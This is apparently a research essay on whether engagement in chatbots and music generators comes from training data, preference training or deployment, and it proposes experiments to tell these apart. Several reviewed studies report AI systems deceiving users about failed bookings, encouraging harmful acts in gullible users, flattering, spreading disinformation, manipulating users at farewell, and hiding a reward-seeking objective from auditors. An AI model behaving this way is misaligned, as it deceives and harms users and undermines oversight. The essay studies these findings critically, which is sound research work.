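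This account partly conflicts with that of the OpenAI employee whom Willison quoted, who blamed a system message for the flattery. Both could be right, but in its longer account OpenAI attributes the flattery to training and describes the prompt only as a quick remedy. OpenAI calls this an "early assessment", though, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. OpenAI compared the update with an earlier trained model, so its account doesn't show how much the base model would have flattered users.

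User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the update reacted positively, so OpenAI released it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage. In such trials, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". These patterns may include return visits, but OpenAI doesn't specify which ones it considered or how much they mattered.

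Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore served both as a reward in training and as a measure of whether the training had worked. If the updated model had learned to win thumbs-up by flattering people, then flattery partly explains its high approval in the trial that should have caught the problem. The testers' impressions were more useful because nobody had trained the model to please them.

### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

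*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest experiment on engagement with live users. It used Chai Research's app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The team started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further to predict text from novels and other literature. Nobody had trained this chatbot on people's judgments, so it counts as a base model and makes a good control.

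The researchers then trained reward models on users' behaviour. One predicted whether the conversation would continue after a reply, and another whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n selection, left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

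Chai randomly assigned new users to one of these systems or the plain chatbot and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the change relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
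| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies for engagement made a base model considerably more engaging. If 10% of the plain chatbot's users were still active on day 30, a 30% improvement would raise this to 13%. Picking the best of four replies gives a divergence from the base model of at most 0.64 nats per reply, but this can add up to 6.4 nats over ten replies, so mild selection on each turn can greatly change a whole conversation.

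Rewarding longer conversations lengthened them most but increased return visits least. Rewarding replies that users were predicted to accept barely lengthened conversations but apparently brought back twice as many extra people. The uncertainty on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the difference is likely but not certain. Whether users rejected a reply, which is close to a stated preference, was a better guide to return visits here than whether they kept talking. A user may keep talking because the chatbot has misunderstood them, and then not come back.

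Explicit ratings were less useful for lengthening conversations. A reward model that predicted whether users would give a reply the maximum four stars raised average conversation length by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. A model that predicted whether users would give two or more stars raised average length by 8.7%.

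Another comparison by Irvine and colleagues comes close to testing the data explanation against selection on behaviour. They replaced their chatbot with Pygmalion, another version of GPT-J with different fine-tuning. Compared with the original chatbot alone, conversations were 16% longer with Pygmalion alone, 37% longer with the original chatbot and a reward model, and 54% longer with Pygmalion and the reward model, almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. Changing the imitation training therefore had a substantial effect, though less than half as large as that of adding the reward model.

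The paper warrants some caution because it is an unfinished draft with several figures missing, and its abstract gives gains of up to 70% where the largest in the results is 54%. It also doesn't describe how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones, so the selected ones may have been funnier, more flattering or just more coherent. Even adding two seconds of delay shortened conversations by 6%.

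Chai also planned to train the chatbot itself, as Meta did with AdLlama. It would repeatedly update the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues updated the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, using feedback from simulated users. Language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The training method learns from individual replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. The researchers repeated the cycle of conversation, feedback and training until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

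In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. It had almost never done any of this before training. It had already agreed heavily with users' political opinions, and training increased this.

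The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of what would happen with real users. To make the therapy setting more realistic, the researchers had only some users reward harmful encouragement and described those users as gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

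The rarity of gullible users offers little protection because the formula for the optimal model applies to each conversation separately and doesn't include the share of gullible users. Suppose the original model encourages drug use in one reply out of 1,000, and only gullible users reward this, by 1 more than good advice. At β = 0.1, the optimal model encourages drug use in 96% of its replies to them. If other users penalise encouragement by the same amount, they will practically never see it. With 2% gullible users, about 1.9% of all replies would be harmful, and a test that used only ordinary users would find nothing. Rarity does slow learning, because fewer such conversations appear in training.

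This matches what Williams and colleagues found with standard tests, where the trained models often scored no worse for sycophancy or toxicity than the original model. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead.

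The chatbot could treat two kinds of user differently without having user approval as a goal. Both kinds appeared in its training, so it could have learned which replies were rewarded for each description of a user. When the researchers let it reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

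The experiment can't show whether the feedback training taught the model a new behaviour or brought back an old one, because the original model had safety training. A base model's training data includes plenty of internet text that encourages drug use, so it might produce such replies fairly often for a user who wanted them. Safety training could have hidden that tendency, and the reward for thumbs-up could have restored it. Testing the corresponding base model on the same conversations would help show which happened.

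### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also used simulated people, but rewarded persuasion. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. The researchers trained each model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, shown in the table below, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the two versions.

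The models trained this way won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons against versions without this training. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
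| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou conclude that competition for approval makes models less honest. Nine of the ten rates rose, but some of the increases are tiny. Qwen's increase in misrepresentation, for example, amounts to about four more pitches across 1,024 products. The number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Yet the same training on the same task reduced Llama's disinformation from about 80 posts to 57.

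The abstract exaggerates the connection between gains and harms by combining results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain came from the Llama model trained only on preferred pitches, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise came from the Llama model that also learned from the audience's thoughts. The election figures likewise pair a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen.

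The models already used populist rhetoric in about a quarter of their campaign messages before this training, and the training added two or three percentage points. Imitation of real campaigns could explain most of that quarter, although both models had also already been trained as assistants. The study also had no control model trained on randomly chosen messages, and training a model on its own writing could change its style regardless of which messages the audience preferred.

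El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama, and in 520 of 925 cases (56%) they said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. Training with the simulated audience had therefore made the descriptions more appealing to real people, though participants only stated a preference and did not buy anything.

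### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps give more direct evidence about conversations that go on longer than the user intended. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The companions answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative appeal, such as trying to make the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

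The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. Engagement and preference moved in opposite directions here. A developer who rewarded a chatbot only for getting the next few messages would favour replies that could drive users away.

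These figures concern farewells, which appeared in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets of real chatbot use. If companion chatbots replied manipulatively to these farewells at the same rate, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include such a reply. The rate would be higher among people who talk for longer, because they say goodbye more often.

The researchers saw only the apps' replies, so the study can't separate the effects of training from those of prompting. A company could instruct its companions to discourage people from leaving. A character described as a devoted girlfriend might also say "You're leaving already?" without such an instruction, since a base model would have been trained on many lovers' farewells in fiction. Researchers could measure the prompt's effect by giving the underlying models the same conversations with and without the character's prompt. Testing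 each base model as well would show how much of the behaviour comes from later training.

A reward like Chai's could produce these replies without anyone intending it. To train its reward model on continued conversations, Chai labelled the last reply in each conversation as unengaging. A polite goodbye is nearly always the last reply, so the reward model should learn to give it a low score and to give "Before you go, I want to tell you something" a high one. This is an inference from the labels, as Irvine and colleagues didn't examine farewells. It is also unclear whether Chai was still using such a reward when De Freitas and colleagues tested its app.

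The same labels might encourage teasers in an ordinary chatbot. The engagement-bait study found no teasers in replies from models without a system prompt, but it used single questions, and none of its tests included a user trying to leave.

### What developers say they optimise

Chai openly aims for engagement. Irvine and colleagues write that engagement and entertainment are the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and that companies often try to maximise the share of users who return. They treat a user's decision to keep talking as a sign of enjoyment, but the experiments on farewells contradict this assumption in at least one situation.

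OpenAI has said it isn't trying to maximise time spent in ChatGPT, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trials with users look good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

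That promise doesn't specify how OpenAI will measure satisfaction. If the company asks people weeks later whether ChatGPT's advice was good, the target is still a stated preference, though a better-informed one than an immediate thumbs-up. If it counts how many people are still using ChatGPT, the target is engagement over a longer period. Using that count would penalise replies that drive people away, but also reward a chatbot for making people depend on it.

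## Tests that could separate the explanations

Most comparisons so far changed several things at once. Suno replaced its recordings and its tuning together, and Meta's AdLlama differed from the imitation model in both its training texts and its reward. A decisive experiment would train copies of one music model in different ways and play their songs to listeners who can skip them.

### Four copies of one model

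The base model needs a known training corpus with a play count for each recording. It should also predict the next token, so that researchers can calculate the probability it gives to any song. It would write two songs for each of several thousand prompts, and a first group of listeners would play both and vote for one. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a website that stores how long people listen to each clip alongside their votes, so the same listeners could supply both listening times and votes. The site unlocks voting only after four seconds of each clip. The experiment should drop this rule because many skips come sooner.

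The researchers would then train four kinds of copy:

- The imitation copy learns from the original recordings, weighted toward those with more plays.
- The preference copy learns from the votes by DPO.
- The listening-time copy learns from the same pairs by DPO, but the winner is the song that the listener played for longer.
- The shuffled copy learns from the same pairs, with a coin toss deciding each winner.

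More training on an unchanged mix would barely change a model that had already learned it, so the imitation copy needs the weighting. The weighting also gives the data explanation its best chance. *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training* (2025) describes a precedent for using listening time as a training signal. Its generator's ratings combine listening time with users' scores and other factors, so it can't show the effect of listening time alone.

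The shuffled copy controls for the effects of training itself, which can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised one mathematics model's accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Models from two other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. The training algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, the test questions may have been in its earlier training data, or bad rewards may harm strong models less.

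Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two saved stages of the same language model on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the earlier stage had written the answers, the later stage's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0% on arithmetic problems, while the earlier stage never got above 9.5%. But the later stage's average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Nobody knows whether random labels can have a similar effect for music, but a researcher who trained one copy of each kind could easily mistake a lucky run for the effect of a signal. Training five or more copies of each kind would make that mistake much less likely.

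All the copies should get the same amount of computation and end at the same KL divergence from the base model. Otherwise the listening-time copy might do better only because it had moved further from the base model. To match the divergences, the researchers can adjust β for the copies trained on labels and the exponent on the play counts for the imitation copy. They can estimate each copy's divergence from a sample of its songs. Equal divergence doesn't guarantee equally useful changes, since much of a copy's divergence can come from changes to drum sounds that nobody notices.

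A convenient first target is 0.64 nats, the divergence produced by keeping the best of four songs. The researchers could then add a fifth set of songs without any training, by asking other people to pick the best of four songs from the base model for each prompt.

### Listeners who can skip

The final test should use new listeners and new prompts. Each listener hears songs from every set in random order, and each song is the first that a copy wrote for its prompt. Sessions should last a fixed time, with another song always ready, so that people don't skip songs to finish sooner.

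An early skip could mean a skip within 30 seconds. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) notes that much of the industry uses this threshold to decide whether a stream earns money. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (Montecchio, Roy and Pachet, 2019) found that Spotify users skipped a quarter of all songs within five seconds and heard about half to the end. An early-skip rate of 40% for the base model is therefore plausible.

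Listeners shouldn't know which copy of the model made a song, and they should all get the same description of the music. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), researchers randomly told some of 178 participants that AI had composed the music and others that it came from films. An experiment could use a similar split to check whether the label affects skipping more for one copy than another, for example because its singers sound less human.

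*SMART* (2025) describes a small test of this kind, in which 14 people rated unlabelled excerpts from a base music model and a version tuned on an aesthetic score. The researchers dropped the ratings for four prompts where the base model had produced silence. That is reasonable for measuring how enjoyable the music is, but a listener would skip a silent song. If tuning made silent songs rarer, dropping those ratings would hide part of its effect.

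Fewer early skips don't always mean better songs. Montecchio and colleagues found that skips surge about 3.5 seconds after a song moves from one section to another. A copy trained on listening time could therefore learn to avoid any change in the first 30 seconds, producing songs that people don't skip but have no reason to replay. So the researchers should also let listeners save songs and count how many they replay over the following weeks. This needs a bigger sample because replay counts vary so widely. In the streaming data behind *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback*, the median count for a listener and a track was 1, while the top 1% of pairs had counts above 57.

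### What each explanation predicts

| Copy | Early skips if the data explanation is right | Early skips if the training explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | As few as any other copy | More than the preference and listening-time copies |
| Preference | No fewer than the imitation copy | Clearly fewer than the imitation and shuffled copies |
| Listening time | No fewer than the imitation copy | Fewest of all, if engagement and preference differ |
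| Shuffled | About the same as the base model | About the same as the base model |

The deployment explanation predicts that none of the four copies will differ much from the base model, and that skips will fall only when people choose the best of four songs. Selection should reduce skips under the other explanations too, so a low skip rate for the selected songs favours the deployment explanation only if songs from the trained copies are skipped more often.

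A mixed result is more likely than a clean one. Suppose the early-skip rates are 40% for the base model, 39% for the shuffled copy, 37% for imitation, 35% for preference and 33% for listening time. Training on better-chosen recordings would then lower the rate by three points, training on votes by five, and training on listening time by seven, though the extra training alone might account for one point of each. These reductions might not add up if a developer combined the methods. The experiment would show only what each kind of training can do to this model, not whether Suno's songs owe their appeal to the same cause.

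### How many plays it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in early skips from 40% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level, each set of songs needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 plays

A five-point drop in the early-skip rate is a realistic target. Suppose differences between songs account for a tenth of the variation in people's tendency to skip, and the training reward has a correlation of 0.4 with how well a song prevents skipping. At 0.64 nats, the best possible copy would improve on that quality by 0.4 × √(2 × 0.64), or about 0.45 standard deviations, which would lower the early-skip rate from 40% to about 35%.

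Telling two successful kinds of training apart is much harder. If the early-skip rate is 35% for the preference copy and 33% for the listening-time copy, the same formula gives a required sample of about 8,800 plays for each copy.

The formula also assumes that every play is independent, which would require a new listener and a new song each time. Plays of the same song aren't independent. Donier (2020), in *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms*, describes the pattern of skips over the course of a song as an intrinsic characteristic that is highly stable over time and across regions. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

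1 + (plays per song − 1) × correlation between plays of the same song

If songs account for a tenth of the variation in people's tendency to skip, this correlation is about 0.06. At 20 plays per song, each set would then need 157 songs and about 3,100 plays in total. With fewer than about 90 songs in each set, no number of listeners would be enough, because chance differences between the songs the copies wrote would hide the effect. Giving every copy the same prompts would reduce this problem somewhat.

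Plays by the same listener are also correlated. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019) reports that the best sign that someone won't skip a song is that they heard the previous one to the end. If the preference copy's songs always followed a good song, they would look better than they are, so each listener must hear the songs in a random order.

Ignoring such repetition can make a study look more powerful than it is. *Close to the same*, a psychology paper, reports that a study with 350 people and 26 items had a power of 100% under a standard calculation, but 78% under one that allowed for repeated people and items. *The impact of vividness of visual imagery* uses the same method, which divides the variation in the results between people, items, combinations of the two, and leftover noise. The music experiment would add variation between training runs.

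### Changing the strength of the reward

If a reward for listening time causes people to listen longer, a stronger reward should have a larger effect, at least at first. Researchers could test this by training copies at several divergences, with shuffled copies at each one. In theory, four times the divergence should double the gain, until errors in the reward begin to dominate.

This test needs the ability to change the model's weights or internal activity, and comparing only two strengths can be misleading. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a vector to a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal. They used five strengths and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version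 every weekday for four weeks. Appeal peaked at moderate warmth and was lower for the warmest versions. Comparing only the coldest and warmest versions could have missed most of the effect.

Warm versions began 11 points ahead of cold ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging people found them, but their lead had shrunk to 4 points after 20 sessions. A music experiment with one session per listener might similarly overstate how long a catchier song keeps its appeal.

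A dose-response test identifies a cause only when the experimenter sets the dose. If each new release of a song generator is more engaging than the last, the company may have strengthened its preference training, but it may also have used more data or a larger model.

### Where common and engaging choices differ

Preference training and a weighted corpus can produce identical models, so the best prompts are ones where most popular recordings have one feature but listeners' behaviour favours another. Suppose that 80% of a corpus's ambient piano recordings open slowly, and that the share is the same when recordings are weighted by plays. Suppose also that when researchers edit some of these recordings so that the melody starts at once, listeners skip them less. A model that faithfully imitates the corpus should write quick openings 20% of the time under either weighting. If training on listening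 time gives quick openings a reward advantage of 1.5β, the optimal model writes them 53% of the time.

An outsider could run this test without the weights on any generator whose corpus was public, but sampling settings could distort the result. At a temperature of 0.5, if the opening were a single choice, the imitator's share of quick openings would fall from 20% to about 6%, which could hide a real effect of training. It is safest to compare a tuned model with its own base model at the same settings.

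With access to probabilities, researchers could also make two versions of the same recording, one with the chorus at the start and one with it a minute in, and compare the probabilities that each copy of the model assigns to them. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) uses this logic on language models that biased training had taught to pick option A. The researchers gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work, then swapped the positions of the two texts. One biased model's rate of choosing harm changed by about 84 percentage points, while models trained without the bias hardly changed. The biased model had apparently learned to favour a position rather than harm, although the researchers tried only one such question. The test would be harder to interpret with music than with multiple-choice questions, because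 a clumsy edit could lower a version's probability regardless of where the chorus is.

### Regressing the change in probability on engagement

Rearranging the formula for the optimum of preference training gives

ln(p(x) / p₀(x)) = r(x) / β − ln Z

The left side is how much more probable a song became during training. Researchers who have both models can calculate it for a few thousand songs and regress it on each song's predicted engagement, with a separate constant for each prompt because Z depends on the prompt. A positive slope means training made engaging songs more probable. The regression should also control for sound quality, loudness and the base model's probability, since any of these could explain the slope.

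Even a careful regression can give weight to a signal that training never used. Suppose a developer trained a model only on stated preferences, which have a correlation of 0.6 with engagement. If researchers measure engagement perfectly but their preference scorer puts only 75% of pairs in the right order, a regression on both gives engagement a coefficient about two thirds as large as preference's, because engagement provides information about preference that the scorer missed. Music scorers such as TuneJury are not much more accurate than this, so the regression would be better at showing that training moved toward appealing songs than at showing which reactions the developer collected.

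Using songs from both models would give the regression a wider range, because the tuned model alone may produce few dull songs for comparison.

### Crossing system prompts with model versions

The debate about ChatGPT's teasers would be easier to settle if someone ran the models from before and after the complaints with the system prompts from each period, and counted the teasers in all four combinations. If teasers appear only with the new prompt, with either model, the prompt is the cause. If they appear only with the new model, with either prompt, the change is in the model. If they appear only when the new model and new prompt are combined, neither explanation is complete.

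Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 2% rate takes about 590 answers for each combination of prompt and model. Testing whether the prompt affects one model more than the other takes about twice as many, because it compares two differences. OpenAI could run these tests in an afternoon. An outsider would need the exact prompts and access to both models. Hidden instructions, stored memories or an unannounced update could still spoil the outsider's comparison.

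In the same way, a song app could test each of its models with and without its automatic rewriting of users' requests, and have people listen to the songs. Kirk and colleagues' experiment shows that such designs work with human participants. They randomly varied the model's warmth, the topic and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, which would have been hard to tell from an ordinary product that combines memory with warmth.

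### Counting by recordings and by plays

Someone with the corpus and its play counts, but no access to the model's parameters, could build two reference sets, one weighting all recordings equally and the other weighting each recording by its number of plays. The output of a model trained on unweighted data should be closer to the first set. In the earlier example, catchy songs make up 10% of the first set and 60% of the second, so a generator that produced 55% catchy songs would be much closer to the second.

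That result wouldn't separate a weighted corpus from training on listeners' choices, but comparing many features at once might. If the developer weighted recordings by plays, the generator should match the play-weighted set in tempos, voices and song lengths as well as in catchiness. If it produces far more early choruses than either set contains, the excess probably comes from something else, such as a reward or a system prompt. Duplicate files, sampling settings and an insensitive audio encoder could distort the comparison, so researchers should first check that the method gives the right answer for copies of the generator whose training they know.

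### Does the model itself pursue engagement?

None of these tests would show that a model has engagement as its own goal, rather than habits that happen to hold people's attention. A model with that goal should also do things that training never rewarded, if it has evidence that they would increase engagement.

Anthropic used this idea in 2025, when it trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models and hide that objective, then had four teams investigate the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then used DPO to reward answers that exploited most of these biases, but held out five and removed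 conversations that involved them. Finally, they trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

The main test was whether the model would exploit the five biases that it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. It did so more often after DPO than before. Learning only separate habits would not explain this increase. The researchers conclude that the model had internalised the objective of pleasing reward models.

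The documents presented all the biases together, so DPO might have taught the model to do whatever they describe, without any aim of pleasing anyone. To test this, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and asked about an unrelated article. They attributed the preference to reward models in some versions and to someone else, such as a mathematician, in others. A model that has the objective of pleasing reward models should respond more to the first kind. Llama showed only a small difference, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. For Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points during training. The evidence for a real objective is therefore fairly good for Haiku and weak for Llama.

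The training method also seemed to matter. When the researchers trained Llama to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the rewarded biases more and the held-back biases less than before. But the drop in held-back biases may be due to imperfect filtering. If some examples contained answers that could have exploited a held-back bias but didn't, imitating them would teach the model not to exploit it.

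The same test could work for engagement. Researchers could tell a chatbot, through some invented articles, that people keep talking after answers that mention a river and, through others, that mathematicians admire answers that mention a bridge. A chatbot that pursued engagement should start mentioning rivers more than bridges. To rule out ordinary helpfulness, the researchers would also need a version in which they tell the chatbot that mentioning a river keeps people talking but leaves them less satisfied. A music generator is a poor subject for this test unless it can read and use a description of its audience.

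Anthropic's developers built this objective into the model, so the audit shows what evidence of a goal could look like, not that training on users' choices tends to create one.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. They compare these predictions with random guessing:

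goal-directedness = maximum over b of the average of [ln π_b(decision) − ln(1 / number of options)]

Here π_b(decision) is the probability of the decision for an agent that pursues the goal with competence b. At b = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high b it almost always picks the best option. In the paper's example, a mouse moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also moves toward it 80% of the time, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. Choosing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always fled from it, because its behaviour depends just as strongly on where the cheese is.

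The measure can distinguish a habit from a goal only in the right circumstances. Suppose a song generator reads a description of its audience, and its supposed goal is to keep that audience listening. Some audiences keep listening only if the chorus comes early, and others only if it comes late.

| Generator | Tested on | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes an early chorus | Audiences that like early choruses | 0.69 |
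| Always writes an early chorus | Both audiences equally | 0 |
| Suits the audience 80% of the time | Both audiences equally | 0.19 |
| Always suits the audience | Both audiences equally | 0.69 |

The generator with a fixed habit gets a perfect score when tested on the audience that the habit suits, and zero when the audience varies. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that observing behaviour when the circumstances are deliberately changed might distinguish true goals from ones that only fit the original circumstances.

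The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation looks perfectly directed toward making those choices, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text. The outcome would have to be something the text affects, such as whether a user replies. Past records aren't enough to measure that, so researchers would have to run different policies on real or simulated people. MacDermott and colleagues ran their own experiments on a grid of 40 squares, which is far simpler than a conversation. An optimal agent's goal-directedness score for its true goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, if nearly every song keeps a certain audience listening, a generator's success with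 that audience is very weak evidence that it optimises for engagement.

### Inferring a reward from outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small language models they had trained to be less toxic. They fitted a reward for each that scored non-toxic outputs higher than toxic ones. The fitted rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Training the smaller model on its fitted reward reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward had.

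However, the researchers had already sorted the examples by toxicity, so it is unsurprising that the fitted reward measured toxicity. An auditor of a commercial chatbot would have to compare outputs without knowing which quality mattered, and might find a reward for length or politeness instead.

Many rewards also fit the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's fitted reward during a single run. They show eight that worked about equally well but assigned quite different scores, some mainly penalising toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones. They regard this variety as a strength because each version offers a possible interpretation. It is useful for choosing a reward for a new model, but not for finding out what an existing model optimises for. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025)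 suggests using models of how people infer one another's aims as a further check on such rewards. This could rule out some implausible rewards, but would probably still leave more than one.

Even a perfectly fitted reward wouldn't show that a model has a goal, because a perfect fit is always available. For any tuned model p and base model p₀, define

r(x) = β ln(p(x) / p₀(x))

The tuned model is exactly the optimum for this reward, whether the developer trained it on listening time, more recordings, or the results of coin tosses. Such a reward describes how the model changed, which may be useful, but a shuffled copy with no preference for anything listeners enjoy would have one too. A reward fitted in one setting counts as evidence of a goal only if it predicts what the model does in another, especially where the model's earlier behaviour would fail.

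### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can measure how engaging a generator's output is without access to its weights or training data. They could send 200 prompts to a song generator, keep the first song each time, and mix these songs with lesser-known human recordings. They could then measure how often listeners skip each track without telling them which ones were generated. This design removes the effects of selection by users and feeds. If the service always makes two versions, they could pick one by coin toss.

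Researchers should save the songs that models generate. When Suno replaced its earlier models in September 2026, anyone without a stored sample lost the chance to compare old and new versions on the same prompts. Music Arena's records allow another test, which is to compare votes with listening time. If one system wins more votes than another but people stop its clips sooner, its developer may have optimised for stated preference more than for attention. Or the system may just write strong openings that let people decide quickly.

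Outsiders can test chatbots by writing their own system prompts through the API and counting the bids for attention in the replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a rubric that a language model can apply, covering cliffhangers, guilt about leaving, excitement at the user's return, and several other patterns. The rubric is broad enough to count "Feel free to reach out anytime", which a chatbot could produce just by imitating polite customer service, so researchers should count each category separately and have people check a sample of the ratings.

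Automated auditors can help when nobody knows which behaviour to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 language models and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat access and ten guesses, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. It reliably identified flattery and emotional bonding, which show up in everyday answers. But every model had a hidden behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. Finding flattery also doesn't show whether it came from imitation, preference training or a prompt.

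Logs that users donate can show which messages are associated with long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative position. More messages remain halfway through a long conversation than halfway through a short one, so this result shows little more than that romantic messages appear in longer conversations. It doesn't establish that the romance kept people talking, because people who were already attached to a chatbot might both talk for longer and receive more such messages. Comparing conversations that had reached the same number of messages would be better, but only random assignment could establish the cause.

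Outsiders can also study the reward models that researchers have published. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a method that only requires submitting outputs and reading their scores. A language model suggests possible biases, the method measures each one, and the language model then proposes variations on the most promising. Someone could apply this to an open music scorer and then look for the same biases in a commercial generator's songs. If the scorer rewarded something that listeners dislike, such as a faint hiss, and the songs contained it, that would be evidence that the developer had trained the generator with that scorer or a similar one. Catchy choruses would be much weaker evidence, because listeners like them too.
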